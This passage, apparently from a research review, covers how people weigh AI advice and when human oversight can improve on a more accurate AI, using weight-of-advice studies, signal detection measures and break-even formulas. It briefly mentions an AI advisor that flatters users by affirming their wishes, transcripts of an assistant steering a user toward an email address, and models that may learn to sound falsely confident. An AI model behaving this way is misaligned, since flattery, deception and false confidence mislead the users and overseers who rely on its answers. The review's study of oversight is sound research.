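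Half of the participants learned how accurate the AI was, including how often it was right about people over and under 21. This made no significant difference to their final accuracy. On average, participants gave a weight of 0.34 to recommendations that contradicted their own judgments. The weight was about 0.03 lower for each 10 points of confidence they had in their own judgments, on a 100-point scale, and about 0.03 higher for each 10 points of accuracy they attributed to the AI. These are correlations from a survey after the task, so they don't show that raising someone's confidence would lower the weight.

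*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) compared three labels for advice in a forecasting game in which 69 participants acted as city managers. In separate rounds, numerical advice appeared to come from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. A single weight fitted to all the forecasts for each source was 0.65 for the city's AI and 0.55 for each of the other two, with wide and overlapping confidence intervals. Averaging each participant's weight of advice instead reversed the order, giving 0.38 for the city's AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert. These small differences may not come from the labels at all, because each source also advised on different tasks, in a fixed order. The participant averages are close to the 39% that Bailey and colleagues found across the older literature.

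### Conversation and trust

An AI model that talks to people might influence them more than one that displays a number. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 572 participants, some of whom served as human advisors. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize to give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, they discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, with one of the human advisors, or with no one.

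People rated the AI 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisors, and more rational and convincing by about as much. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The data were about five times as likely if the AI and human advisors had the same effect on donations as if their effects differed. They were only about twice as likely if the AI had no effect as if it had one, so a modest effect remains possible.

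The AI argued for much the same thing as the human advisors, so the result doesn't show that people resisted its arguments. When advisors named a sum, it averaged £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for the humans. When the researchers had put the decision to the model directly, it had chosen to give away the whole £97 in all 20 trials, so it seems to have adjusted its advice to the person in the conversation. In 87% of conversations, it affirmed what the participant wanted to do, compared with 47% for human advisors. An advisor that agrees with people can earn their trust without changing their decisions. In oversight, that trust might do harm later, when the advisor recommends something wrong.

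The donation decision also has no correct answer, so nobody can say how much weight the advice deserved. Trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring how people use advice.

### Answering when one doesn't know

The participants who looked at faces had an opinion before the advice arrived. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that people responded very differently to advice on questions they had little basis for answering. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong.

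The next table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer. In the conditions with money at stake, a correct answer earned $0.10, a wrong one lost $0.10, and declining cost nothing.

| Experiment | Participants | No stakes, without AI | No stakes, with AI | Stakes, without AI | Stakes, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live model, on request | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: prepared wrong answers, on request | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
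| 2: participants also rated their confidence | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the stakes before each question | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice appeared automatically | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In the second experiment, without money at stake, access to the AI reduced correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76. Money made people somewhat more careful. They consulted the AI on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and correct answers with the AI available rose to 17%. But they still almost never declined to answer, even though the payments made answering worthwhile only when an answer was more likely to be right than wrong. In earlier experiments that Gino reviews, paying people for accuracy made them use more advice from others. Payment may therefore make people more careful with advice without making them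 generally more or less trusting.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. Only the researchers knew that, though. Someone who has found AI models reliable on other questions about films has some reason to trust one here, and the model's wrong answers were plausible. The experiments also had no human advisor for comparison, so a confident friend might have had the same effect. They do show that people readily accept an advisor's answers on questions it usually gets wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a similar result from Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied an AI's accuracy. People who consulted a mistaken AI became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect.

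The contrast with the experiments on photographs of faces suggests that whether the judge already has a view matters more than whether the advisor is an AI. People under-used an AI that was usually right when they had a view of their own, but accepted answers from one that was usually wrong when they didn't. This is an inference, because the two sets of experiments differ in many other ways, including the form of the advice and whether people had to record a first answer.

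### Several AI advisors

An overseer can also ask several AI models the same question. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested this with 348 participants. Each made 50 predictions of one kind, either whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their partner again. Participants answered, read advice and reasons from one, three or five AI advisors, and answered again. Each advisor was a small statistical model that was right 70% of the time, and a language model wrote its reasons.

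Three advisors helped more than one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three advisors and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. Five advisors did not improve accuracy further. The number of advisors had little effect on how readily people changed their answers, but agreement among them had a large effect. The following figures are for panels of three.

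| Task | Switched to the majority's answer: unanimous / split | Gave up a correct first answer when the majority was wrong: unanimous / split |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% / 44% | 79% / 40% |
| Reoffending | 56% / 28% | 58% / 25% |
| Dating | 63% / 35% | 68% / 35% |

In panels of five, a single dissenter cut the switching rate from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task. The drop on the income task, from 88% to 74%, was not statistically significant. Tsuchiya and Baba also gave some advisors human faces, names and a conversational tone, but this did not significantly change how much people relied on them.

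Following a unanimous panel is partly reasonable. Three independent advisors who are each right 70% of the time will all agree on 37% of yes-or-no questions, and they will be right on 93% of those. But if the three are copies of one model that always give the same answer, their unanimous answer is right only 70% of the time. Wanzel, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) note in *Do judges prefer advisors with dependent or independent errors?* that advisors whose errors depend on one another tend to agree more while being less accurate. AI models that learned from similar data are likely to share errors, so an overseer who counts their votes will give their agreement too much weight.

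### Which of these conditions oversight has

Several of the conditions that lead people to give advice more weight are common when they supervise AI more capable than themselves. The last column of the table below describes an overseer who could not easily have done the task alone.

| Condition | Effect on the weight people give advice | Typical AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| The question is hard for the judge | Raises it; the evidence that it becomes too high is in doubt | Yes |
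| The judge is confident in their own answer | Lowers it | Often not, except among experts |
| The judge has made no first judgment | Raises it in some experiments with estimates; results are mixed when people choose between options | Often, because the overseer can read the AI's answer first |
| Advice comes in conversation instead of as a number | Unknown; conversation with an AI earned more trust than conversation with a person but did not change donations | Often |
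| The advisor is an AI instead of a person | Little difference in recent comparisons; older studies found a higher weight before people saw errors and avoidance afterwards | Always |
| Several advisors agree | Raises it, even when they are wrong | Sometimes, and the AIs may share errors |

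## Telling right advice from wrong

People accept more advice when a question is hard or when several advisors agree, but the weight of advice doesn't show whether the extra advice they accept is right. Suppose an overseer disagrees with an AI on 100 yes-or-no questions, the AI is right on 80 of them, and the overseer accepts the AI's answer on 50. An overseer who can't tell right answers from wrong ones would accept about 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and end with 50 correct answers. An overseer who is good at spotting mistakes might accept 48 right answers and two wrong ones, and end with 66 correct, despite taking the same amount of advice. But accepting the AI's answer every time would give 80 correct answers, so an overseer can be good at spotting mistakes and still do worse than the AI.

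### Hit rates and false alarms

Signal detection theory measures how much advice people take separately from how well they tell right advice from wrong. Psychologists use it to study tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who oversee AI. The hit rate is how often an overseer who first disagreed with the advice adopts it when it is right, and the false-alarm rate is how often that overseer adopts it when it is wrong. In the example, the overseer who is better at telling right advice from wrong has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, while the other overseer has a rate of 50% for both.

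Signal detection theory assumes that each piece of advice gives the overseer an impression of how sound it is. Right advice seems sounder on average, but some wrong advice seems sounder than some right advice. The overseer accepts advice that seems sounder than a threshold. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong advice, in standard deviations. Response bias, c, measures how strict the threshold is.

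d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The average rates in *Beyond AI advice*, which reanalyses ten data sets, are 34% for hits and 20% for false alarms. These become −0.41 and −0.84, giving a d′ of 0.43 and a c of 0.63. An overseer with a d′ of 0 can't tell right advice from wrong. With a d′ of 0.43, an overseer shown one right and one wrong piece of advice side by side would pick the right one about 62% of the time. The positive c means these people tended to reject advice.

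An overseer who becomes more trusting accepts more right advice and more wrong advice, while d′ stays the same. Two groups can also reach the same accuracy with different thresholds for accepting advice, one by missing more of the AI's mistakes and the other by rejecting more of its right answers. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) calls for evaluations that look for this difference, which accuracy alone doesn't show. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes between losses from following the AI too often or too rarely and losses from failing to tell cases apart.

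### When the final say improves on the AI

The hit and false-alarm rates also determine how accurate the overseer's final answers will be. Let h be the share of yes-or-no questions that the human would answer correctly alone, and a the share that the AI answers correctly. *Beyond AI advice* gives the accuracy of a human who answers first, sees the AI's answer and then decides:

final accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × (1 − false-alarm rate) + (1 − h) × a × hit rate

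The formula assumes that people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it, and that the AI's errors are independent of theirs. The next table applies it to 1,000 questions, with an AI that is right 95% of the time, a human who is right 60% of the time, and rates of 34% and 20%.

| Who is right at first | Term in the formula | Questions | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | h × a | 570 | 570 |
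| Only the human | h × (1 − a) × (1 − false-alarm rate) | 30 | 24 |
| Only the AI | (1 − h) × a × hit rate | 380 | 129 |
| Neither | none | 20 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 723 |

Advice raises the human from 600 correct answers to 723, but the AI alone would have had 950. The overseer fixes 24 of the AI's errors and spoils 251 of its right answers. To beat the AI, the overseer has to fix more than they spoil:

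h × (1 − a) × (1 − false-alarm rate) > (1 − h) × a × (1 − hit rate)

Dividing both sides by h × (1 − a) × (1 − hit rate) gives the break-even condition:

(1 − false-alarm rate) / (1 − hit rate) > [a / (1 − a)] / [h / (1 − h)]

The left side is the rate at which the overseer rejects wrong advice divided by the rate at which they reject right advice. The right side is the AI's odds of being right divided by the human's. The AI's odds here are 0.95/0.05, or 19, and the human's are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the overseer must reject wrong advice more than 12.7 times as often as right advice. If the overseer accepts right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time, the ratio is 0.80/0.66, or about 1.2.

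| AI accuracy | Ratio needed if the human is right 60% of the time | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| 95% | 12.7 | 8.1 | 4.8 |
| 99% | 66 | 42 | 25 |

In theory, an overseer with any discrimination could pass this test by rejecting only the advice that seems most obviously wrong, but the gain would usually be tiny. The following figures give the best result at each level of discrimination for the AI that is right 95% of the time and the human who is right 60% of the time, if the overseer sets the threshold perfectly.

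| Discrimination (d′) | AI errors fixed, of 30 | Right answers spoiled, of 380 | Correct in the end, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 950.0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 950.2 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 4.4 | 957.4 |
| 3 | 22.3 | 3.6 | 968.7 |

An overseer with a d′ of 0.43 would have to accept all but about one in 60 million of the AI's errors just to break even. Telling the overseer to trust the AI more or less changes only their threshold for accepting its advice. For the final say to be worth having against a much better AI, the overseer would need to be far better at telling right advice from wrong.

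Shared mistakes make the test harder still. If the questions the AI gets wrong are also hard for people, the human might be right on only 15 of the AI's 50 errors instead of 30. If the human's overall accuracy stayed at 60%, the AI would be right and the human wrong on 365 questions, and the required ratio would rise from 12.7 to 24.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models another problem with shared information, which is that people may count the same evidence twice. For example, a doctor may read a test result and then see an AI recommendation that already takes the result into account. In the model, the benefit of advice is what the AI adds to the human's knowledge minus the loss from using the advice badly. A weak AI can therefore make people worse at the task even if its advice contains something new. If people don't learn to use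 the advice better, a sufficiently capable AI is always more accurate alone than with a human deciding.

### What a missed error costs

So far every mistake has counted the same, but an AI error that the overseer misses may do more harm than a right answer that the overseer rejects. If it does k times as much harm, each error the overseer fixes counts k times, and the ratio needed falls from 12.7 to 12.7/k. That is 2.5 if a missed error is five times as harmful, and about 1.3 if it is ten times as harmful. An overseer with a hit rate of 34% and a false-alarm rate of 20% would become worth having when a missed error is about 10.5 times as harmful. Above 12.7 times, even a person who ignored the AI and always kept their own answer would do better than the AI alone.

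In some kinds of oversight, one type of mistake could plausibly be this much worse than the other. If a reviewer wrongly stops a change to a program, a colleague may spend half an hour checking it, while a security hole that gets through could take days to repair. The case for human review of a more accurate AI therefore often depends on some mistakes being worse than others, and an evaluation that reports only accuracy leaves this out.

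Accuracy also makes an overseer who approves everything look better than they are. This overseer has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, gets 950 of the 1,000 questions right, and catches none of the 50 errors. The overseer with rates of 34% and 20% prevents 24 errors but gets only 723 questions right. An employer who ranked the two by accuracy would reward the one who does no checking, even though the company would get the same answers without that person.

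People may also become worse at catching errors as the AI improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that higher accuracy makes errors rarer, and that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. If people do become worse at catching errors, the false-alarm rate would rise at the same time as the break-even ratio.

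### Ten sets of decisions with AI advice

*Beyond AI advice* covers over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. Dermatologists looked for skin cancer, endoscopists assessed growths in the colon, and members of the public judged deepfake videos, news headlines, online reviews and the chance that an offender would be arrested again. The AI systems were right 77% of the time on average. Most were specialised classifiers that gave a label or a probability, but ChatGPT 3.5 checked the headlines.

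People's initial answers differed from the AI's in about a third of cases. In 21 of every 100 cases the AI was right and the person wrong, and people then adopted its answer 34% of the time. In another 13 the AI was wrong and the person right, and people rejected its answer 80% of the time. Advice therefore corrected about 7.1 answers per 100 cases and spoiled 2.6, which raised people's score from about 69 correct to 73.5, compared with 77 for the AI alone. To match the AI, people needed to reject wrong advice at 1.6 times (21/13) the rate at which they rejected right advice, but they rejected it at only 1.2 times that rate (80% versus 66%).

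The paper concludes that people took too little AI advice and weren't good enough at telling right advice from wrong. Taking more advice would have helped in the fake hotel review dataset, where the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone were right 51% of the time. In the book review dataset, people and AI were both right more than 80% of the time, and people's threshold for accepting advice was already close to neutral, so only getting better at telling right advice from wrong could have helped much. Less accurate participants had the most to gain from advice, but they didn't consistently take more of it.

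A separate estimate from the same data shows that advice moved people towards the AI's answer by almost the same amount whether it was right or wrong. Compared with people working alone, people with advice were about 5.5 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and about 5.3 points less accurate when it was wrong. When people disagreed with the advice, they resisted it more often if it was wrong than if it was right. But they also disagreed with wrong advice more often, so it had more opportunities to mislead them. The gain from advice came mostly from the AI being right more often than wrong, rather than from people judging the advice well.

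In four of the ten datasets, different people answered with and without advice, so the data don't show whether any individual changed their mind. For these datasets, the researchers inferred the hit and false-alarm rates by comparing the two groups on each case, and counted any movement away from the AI's answer as zero acceptance.

### A second person in place of advice

The researchers recommend a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which nobody has to judge advice. A person and the AI answer independently, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person answers the question, and that answer decides the case. The table compares this with ordinary advice, using the paper's average rates for 100 cases.

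| Who is right at first | Cases | Correct when the AI advises | Correct when a second person breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the AI | 21 | 7.1 | 14.9 |
| Only the first person | 13 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 73.5 | 77.0 |

The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, about twice as often as people who received its answer as advice. The totals are approximate because the paper averages each rate separately. The paper directly estimates the method's advantage over advice at 4.45 percentage points. The method did better than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. The method needs a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

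Across all cases where the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice and 17 points less accurate than people alone. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, while people who received it as advice rejected it 80% of the time. People often get the same cases wrong as the AI, and the second person isn't already committed to the correct answer, as the first person is.

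For oversight, that weakness may outweigh the gain in accuracy. Per 100 cases, ordinary advice leads people to reject about 7.8 more right answers than the tie-breaking method but stops about 4.3 more AI errors. If a missed error does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a wrongly rejected answer, ordinary advice is better. Neither method catches the ten errors that the first person shares with the AI, because nothing prompts anyone to look again. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a unanimous panel looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

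Tie-breaking also loses its advantage over the AI as the AI pulls ahead. If all errors are independent, the second person acts like an overseer with a hit rate of h and a false-alarm rate of 1 − h. The break-even condition then becomes

[h / (1 − h)]² > a / (1 − a)

The method improves on an AI that is right 95% of the time only if people are right more than 81% of the time. With people who are right 60% of the time, it would be right on about 82% of questions, which is better than the 72% for ordinary advice but far below the AI. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds in simulations that the method beats both the AI and a majority vote of three people when the AI is slightly more accurate than the people and makes different mistakes from theirs. When the AI is better and its decisions are highly correlated with people's, the AI alone is the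 most accurate.

The researchers simulated tie-breaking in these comparisons by taking answers people had already given without AI help and combining them in every possible pair. A real tie-breaker would see an unusually hard set of cases, and might guess that a colleague and an AI had disagreed. The method also did worse than advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons, all on the hotel reviews, where people alone did little better than chance. Of the ten datasets, that one most resembles supervising an AI on tasks people can't do.

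### Where people could correct a language model

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test with oversight in mind, reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They assembled 1,886 items from nine sources, including graduate-level science questions, long texts, factual searches and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each item 20 times, and the researchers took its most common answer. They also collected answers from 420 people who had experience evaluating AI but were not experts in the subjects.

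Xu and colleagues set aside one source of test items on which the model was nearly perfect. On the remaining items, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of three people was right 49.9% of the time. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of items. If their errors had been independent, that share would have been about 15%. Even a perfect rule for choosing between the model's answer and the people's could therefore have added only about nine percentage points to the model's accuracy. The rules they tried, which compared the people's stated confidence with the model's, added at most 0.4 points, and the study was too small to distinguish a gain of that size from chance.

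People could search online and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely only on those tools. Some of the "human" answers may therefore contain AI mistakes, which would make the 8.9% smaller than if people had worked unaided.

The deception transcripts offered more room for correction. In one set, people noticed when an assistant was steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the model detected suspicious links. In another, people and the model disagreed on 60% of the transcripts. But the model's confidence was no higher on the items it got right than on those it got wrong, so it couldn't be used to choose which items a person should decide. These sets had only about 60 test items each.

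Xu and colleagues then studied 122 items on which the model was least confident. A new group of 46 people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. Their accuracy was 38.3%, compared with 28.4% without help and 37.7% for the model alone. About two-thirds of the gain came from the 46 items that the model had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the other 76, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which was not a statistically significant difference. People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

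Rejecting a wrong suggestion helped less here than in a yes-or-no task. Many of the items offered several answer options or none, and people who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 28.9% of the time. A programmer who rejects faulty code has the same problem, because they still need a program that works. The break-even ratio counts every rejected error as a correct answer, so it is too lenient for such tasks.

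### Too little reliance in one study and too much in the other

*Beyond AI advice* describes people who cling to their own answers, while Xu and colleagues describe people who rely on the AI too much. The findings conflict largely because the two studies counted different things. The 34% and 20% rates cover only cases in which a person had first disagreed with the AI. The participants who saw the two suggestions had given no first answer, so the 77% and 61% rates include people who would have chosen the same answer anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) warns that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first decision matches the advice.

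The table makes the two comparable by adding back the cases in which people had agreed with the AI from the start. It also includes an experiment from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), in which 240 people saw GPT-5.1's verdict before saying whether used cars were overpriced.

| Study and cases counted | Final answer matched the AI when it was right | When it was wrong | d′ |
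|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond AI advice*, first disagreements only | 34% | 20% | 0.43 |
| *Beyond AI advice*, all cases | 82% | 55% | 0.79 |
| Xu and colleagues, all cases | 77% | 61% | 0.46 |
| Mishra and colleagues, AI verdict only | 68% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Mishra and colleagues, with further assessments and explanations | 77% | 65% | 0.38 |

By the same count, people in the ten datasets ended up with the AI's answer about as often as those in Xu and colleagues' study. The higher d′ of 0.79 mostly reflects what people knew before the advice. Their unaided answers already matched the AI's 73% of the time when it was right and 43% when it was wrong, a d′ of 0.77. Xu and colleagues' figures are also rough, because a person who adopted a suggestion could have picked either of two suggestions. When the model's main answer was wrong, 22% of those who adopted a suggestion were still right.

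The choice of questions explains more of the difference. The AI in the ten datasets was right 77% of the time, so people would usually have gained by following it more often. Xu and colleagues picked questions on which the model was unsure, and it was right on only 38% of them. People who follow the AI at the same rate on both sets of questions can therefore follow it too little on one and too much on the other. Across these studies, people accepted right advice only somewhat more often than wrong advice.

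The used-car experiment shows that people can accept more advice without clearly getting better at telling right advice from wrong. GPT-5.1 was right on 75% of the cars, while people who saw its verdict were right on 61.8%. Participants who also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications, each with an explanation, were right on 66.9%, mainly because they followed the AI more often. They accepted right verdicts about ten percentage points more often and wrong ones about eight points more often. Across all participants, overruling the AI turned a right answer into a wrong one more than twice as often as it corrected a mistake.

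Experts who check an AI's output directly may be better at telling right from wrong, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition of good reliance that also requires people to act on the difference. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in the output of an AI system that rates teaching videos, and experts then checked it. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, a d′ of about 1.1. They then revised their own ratings in 21% of the cases where the AI was wrong and 17% of those where it was right. These low revision rates aren't necessarily a failure, because an expert who spots a planted error has good reason to keep their own rating.

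Even that level of discrimination would add little if the AI were much more accurate than the person overseeing it. Suppose an expert who is right 80% of the time alone supervises an AI that is right 95% of the time, and can tell which of them is right when they disagree with a d′ of 1.1. With the best threshold for overruling the AI, the expert would do so in only about 13 of their 230 disagreements per 1,000 questions, raising the number of correct answers from 950 to about 953.

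## The advisor's confidence as a cue

An overseer who can't check an answer can still notice how sure the advisor sounds. People tend to assume that a more confident advisor knows more and is right more often, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. This heuristic helps judges tell right advice from wrong if advisors are surer when they are right. If advisors sound sure about everything, it only makes judges accept more advice, both right and wrong.

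### Why people follow confident advisors

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested the heuristic on college students with two fictional financial advisors. Each advisor estimated the chance that various stocks would rise, and the students then learned what the stocks did. One advisor was fairly well calibrated. The other favored the same outcome for every stock but with 15 points more confidence (for example, 80% instead of 65%). Both were right about 18 of 24 stocks. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), two-thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident advisor. Students also thought this advisor knew more, and in the third experiment they credited the advisor with more correct predictions.

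The students may have made a reasonable but misleading comparison. Suppose the calibrated advisor always says 75% and the overconfident one always says 90%, and both are right on the same 18 of 24 stocks. The overconfident advisor is closer to the outcome on those 18 stocks and further from it on the other six, so someone who checks after each stock which advisor came closer will favour the overconfident one 18 times out of 24. But the calibrated advisor has the lower average squared error, 0.19 compared with 0.21, because the overconfident advisor's six large misses outweigh its 18 small gains.

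Following a confident advisor is sensible when confidence tracks accuracy. In experiments by Sniezek and Van Swol (2001), advisors expressed their own confidence instead of following a script, and judges gave more weight to the confident ones. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility* that confidence and accuracy happened to go together in that study. The advisors also earned more when their judges were right, so bluffing would have cost them money, and the judges knew this.

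Advisors don't always have a reason to be honest about their doubts. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) cite evidence that people prefer advisors who give more precise estimates, and that some advisors knowingly overstate their certainty because they expect to benefit. Gruning and Krueger add that confidence is a poor guide to expertise when feedback is noisy, late or hard to get, because advisors then can't learn when their confidence is justified. An AI model trained on human ratings may have both problems, since raters who can't tell which answers are right may reward the ones that sound confident.

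### When a confident advisor proves wrong

People trust confident advisors less after seeing them make mistakes. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) showed this with fictional court witnesses in two experiments, which Jarrett (2007) describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript, which varied whether the witness was certain or unsure and whether the witness made an error about when a thief left a room. Students found the certain witness more credible than the unsure one, except when the witness had made the error, which reversed the result. In the second, 103 participants compared two witnesses to a car accident. They preferred the confident witness until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their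 own activities earlier that day.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from similar experiments that people presume confidence is a valid cue until they have evidence about the person's calibration. That explains why Tenney's participants could penalize overconfidence while judges with no evidence reward it, but not why Price and Stone's students still preferred the overconfident advisor after seeing the outcomes. Sah and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for that preference. The students had no money at stake, and a 15-point difference in confidence may have been too small for them to notice the poor calibration.

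Sah and colleagues then varied confidence, accuracy and feedback separately. In their second study, 377 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of five people from head-and-shoulders photographs. An advisor who had supposedly seen each person's whole body gave a ten-pound range and was either about 95% or about 30% confident in it. The advisor was right all five times or wrong all five times. After each photograph, some participants learned how far off the advisor had been, some learned nothing, and some could buy this information for one lottery ticket. An accurate estimate earned at most two tickets. The table gives the average weight of advice.

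| Feedback on the advisor | Confident advisor | Unconfident advisor | Advisor always right | Advisor always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (no significant difference) | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| For a fee | 0.77 | 0.54 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

When participants received free feedback, they relied on the advisor's accuracy and largely ignored confidence. Without it, they gave wrong advice as much weight as right advice and came close to adopting whatever the confident advisor said. Overseers who never learn which AI outputs were right are in the same position as participants without free feedback.

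The results for paid feedback suggest that confidence also discourages checking. Only 35% of participants with a confident advisor ever bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. Among participants who bought none, the confident advisor's advice received a weight of 0.83 and the unconfident advisor's 0.42, while among those who bought some, the weights were equal. Participants chose whether to buy feedback, so it may not have caused this difference between buyers and non-buyers. But the researchers assigned the advisor's confidence at random, so confidence did reduce checking. A programmer who tests only the code that an AI seems unsure about will miss the errors it makes confidently.

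Participants' opinions of the advisor were more cautious than their behaviour. They rated the credibility of a confident, accurate advisor 3.54 on a five-point scale without feedback and 4.41 with free feedback, but gave the advice about as much weight in both cases (0.89 and 0.84). An overseer who says they don't fully trust a model may therefore still follow its advice.

Even visible errors don't always harm a confident advisor. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) compared people who stated their confidence with people who conveyed it through manner, such as posture and tone of voice. After learning that these people had performed poorly, participants rated those who had stated their confidence below cautious people, but still rated those who had only acted confident above cautious people. This advantage did not hold when the confident behaviour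 was clearly tied to a claim that could prove false. Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability, because a firm tone of voice makes no specific claim that can be checked. A language model's polished prose may work in the same way, since it also suggests certainty without stating a probability, but this is a guess because the experiments were about people.

Using evidence about calibration also takes attention. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults trusted badly calibrated sources less, but they were worse at this while doing a second task. Five- and six-year-olds used a source's confidence and accuracy but not how well the two matched. An overseer reading unfamiliar code already has a demanding task, so they may struggle to track how often the model was confident but wrong.

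### Two advisors who are both right 70% of the time

An advisor's calibration matters separately from its accuracy. For example, two advisors might each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and get 70 right. Advisor A is 95% confident in every answer, while Advisor B is 90% confident in half of its answers and 50% confident in the rest.

| Advisor | Stated confidence | Questions | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
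| A | 95% | 100 | 70 |
| B | 90% | 50 | 45 |
| B | 50% | 50 | 25 |

A judge who is right 60% of the time alone, whatever the question, can do no better with A than to copy every answer and get 70 right. With B, the judge can copy the 50 confident answers, which gives 45 right, and use their own judgment on the other 50, which gives 30 more. The total is 75, although B is no more accurate than A. The gain disappears if the judge can only guess on the questions B is unsure about.

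A judge who never sees the correct answers cannot know any of this. If they believe the advisors' stated confidence, they will expect A to get 95 right and B to get 70, and will hire A. They will also side with A when the two disagree, even when B is 90% confident. If the advisors' errors are independent, B is right in 79% of those disagreements.

Seeing the correct answers to 20 questions would usually be enough to show that A is overconfident. A would typically miss six of them, and an advisor who really was 95% accurate would miss six or more only about three times in 10,000. It takes more questions to confirm that B's confidence tracks accuracy. B would typically get nine of ten confident answers right and five of ten unsure ones, but if B's confidence were unrelated to accuracy, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still occur by chance about 7% of the time. People don't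 keep these statistics in their heads, so how they learn about an advisor's confidence over repeated trials is a separate question.

Some people might choose B without seeing any answers. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that people who score well on a test of reflective thinking see very confident forecasters as less expert than moderately confident ones, unless the situation seems to justify certainty. Forecasters also seemed more expert when their confidence varied between predictions, even if it was lower on average. This favours B in the example, but it is still only a guess about calibration, and an advisor whose confidence varied at random would benefit too.

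### The judge's own confidence

Judges weigh the advisor's confidence against their own. In the face-judging experiment by Kovach and colleagues, people gave contradictory advice less weight when they were surer of their own answers. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, found a much larger gap between people who did and didn't consider themselves knowledgeable. Their participants made personal finance decisions with an AI that always recommended a good option. Among those who received advice on every decision, people who rated their own financial skill in the top 30% of the sample switched to the AI's recommendation 38.2% of the time, while the others switched 73.4% of the time. A gap remained after the researchers controlled for whether the first choice was already good.

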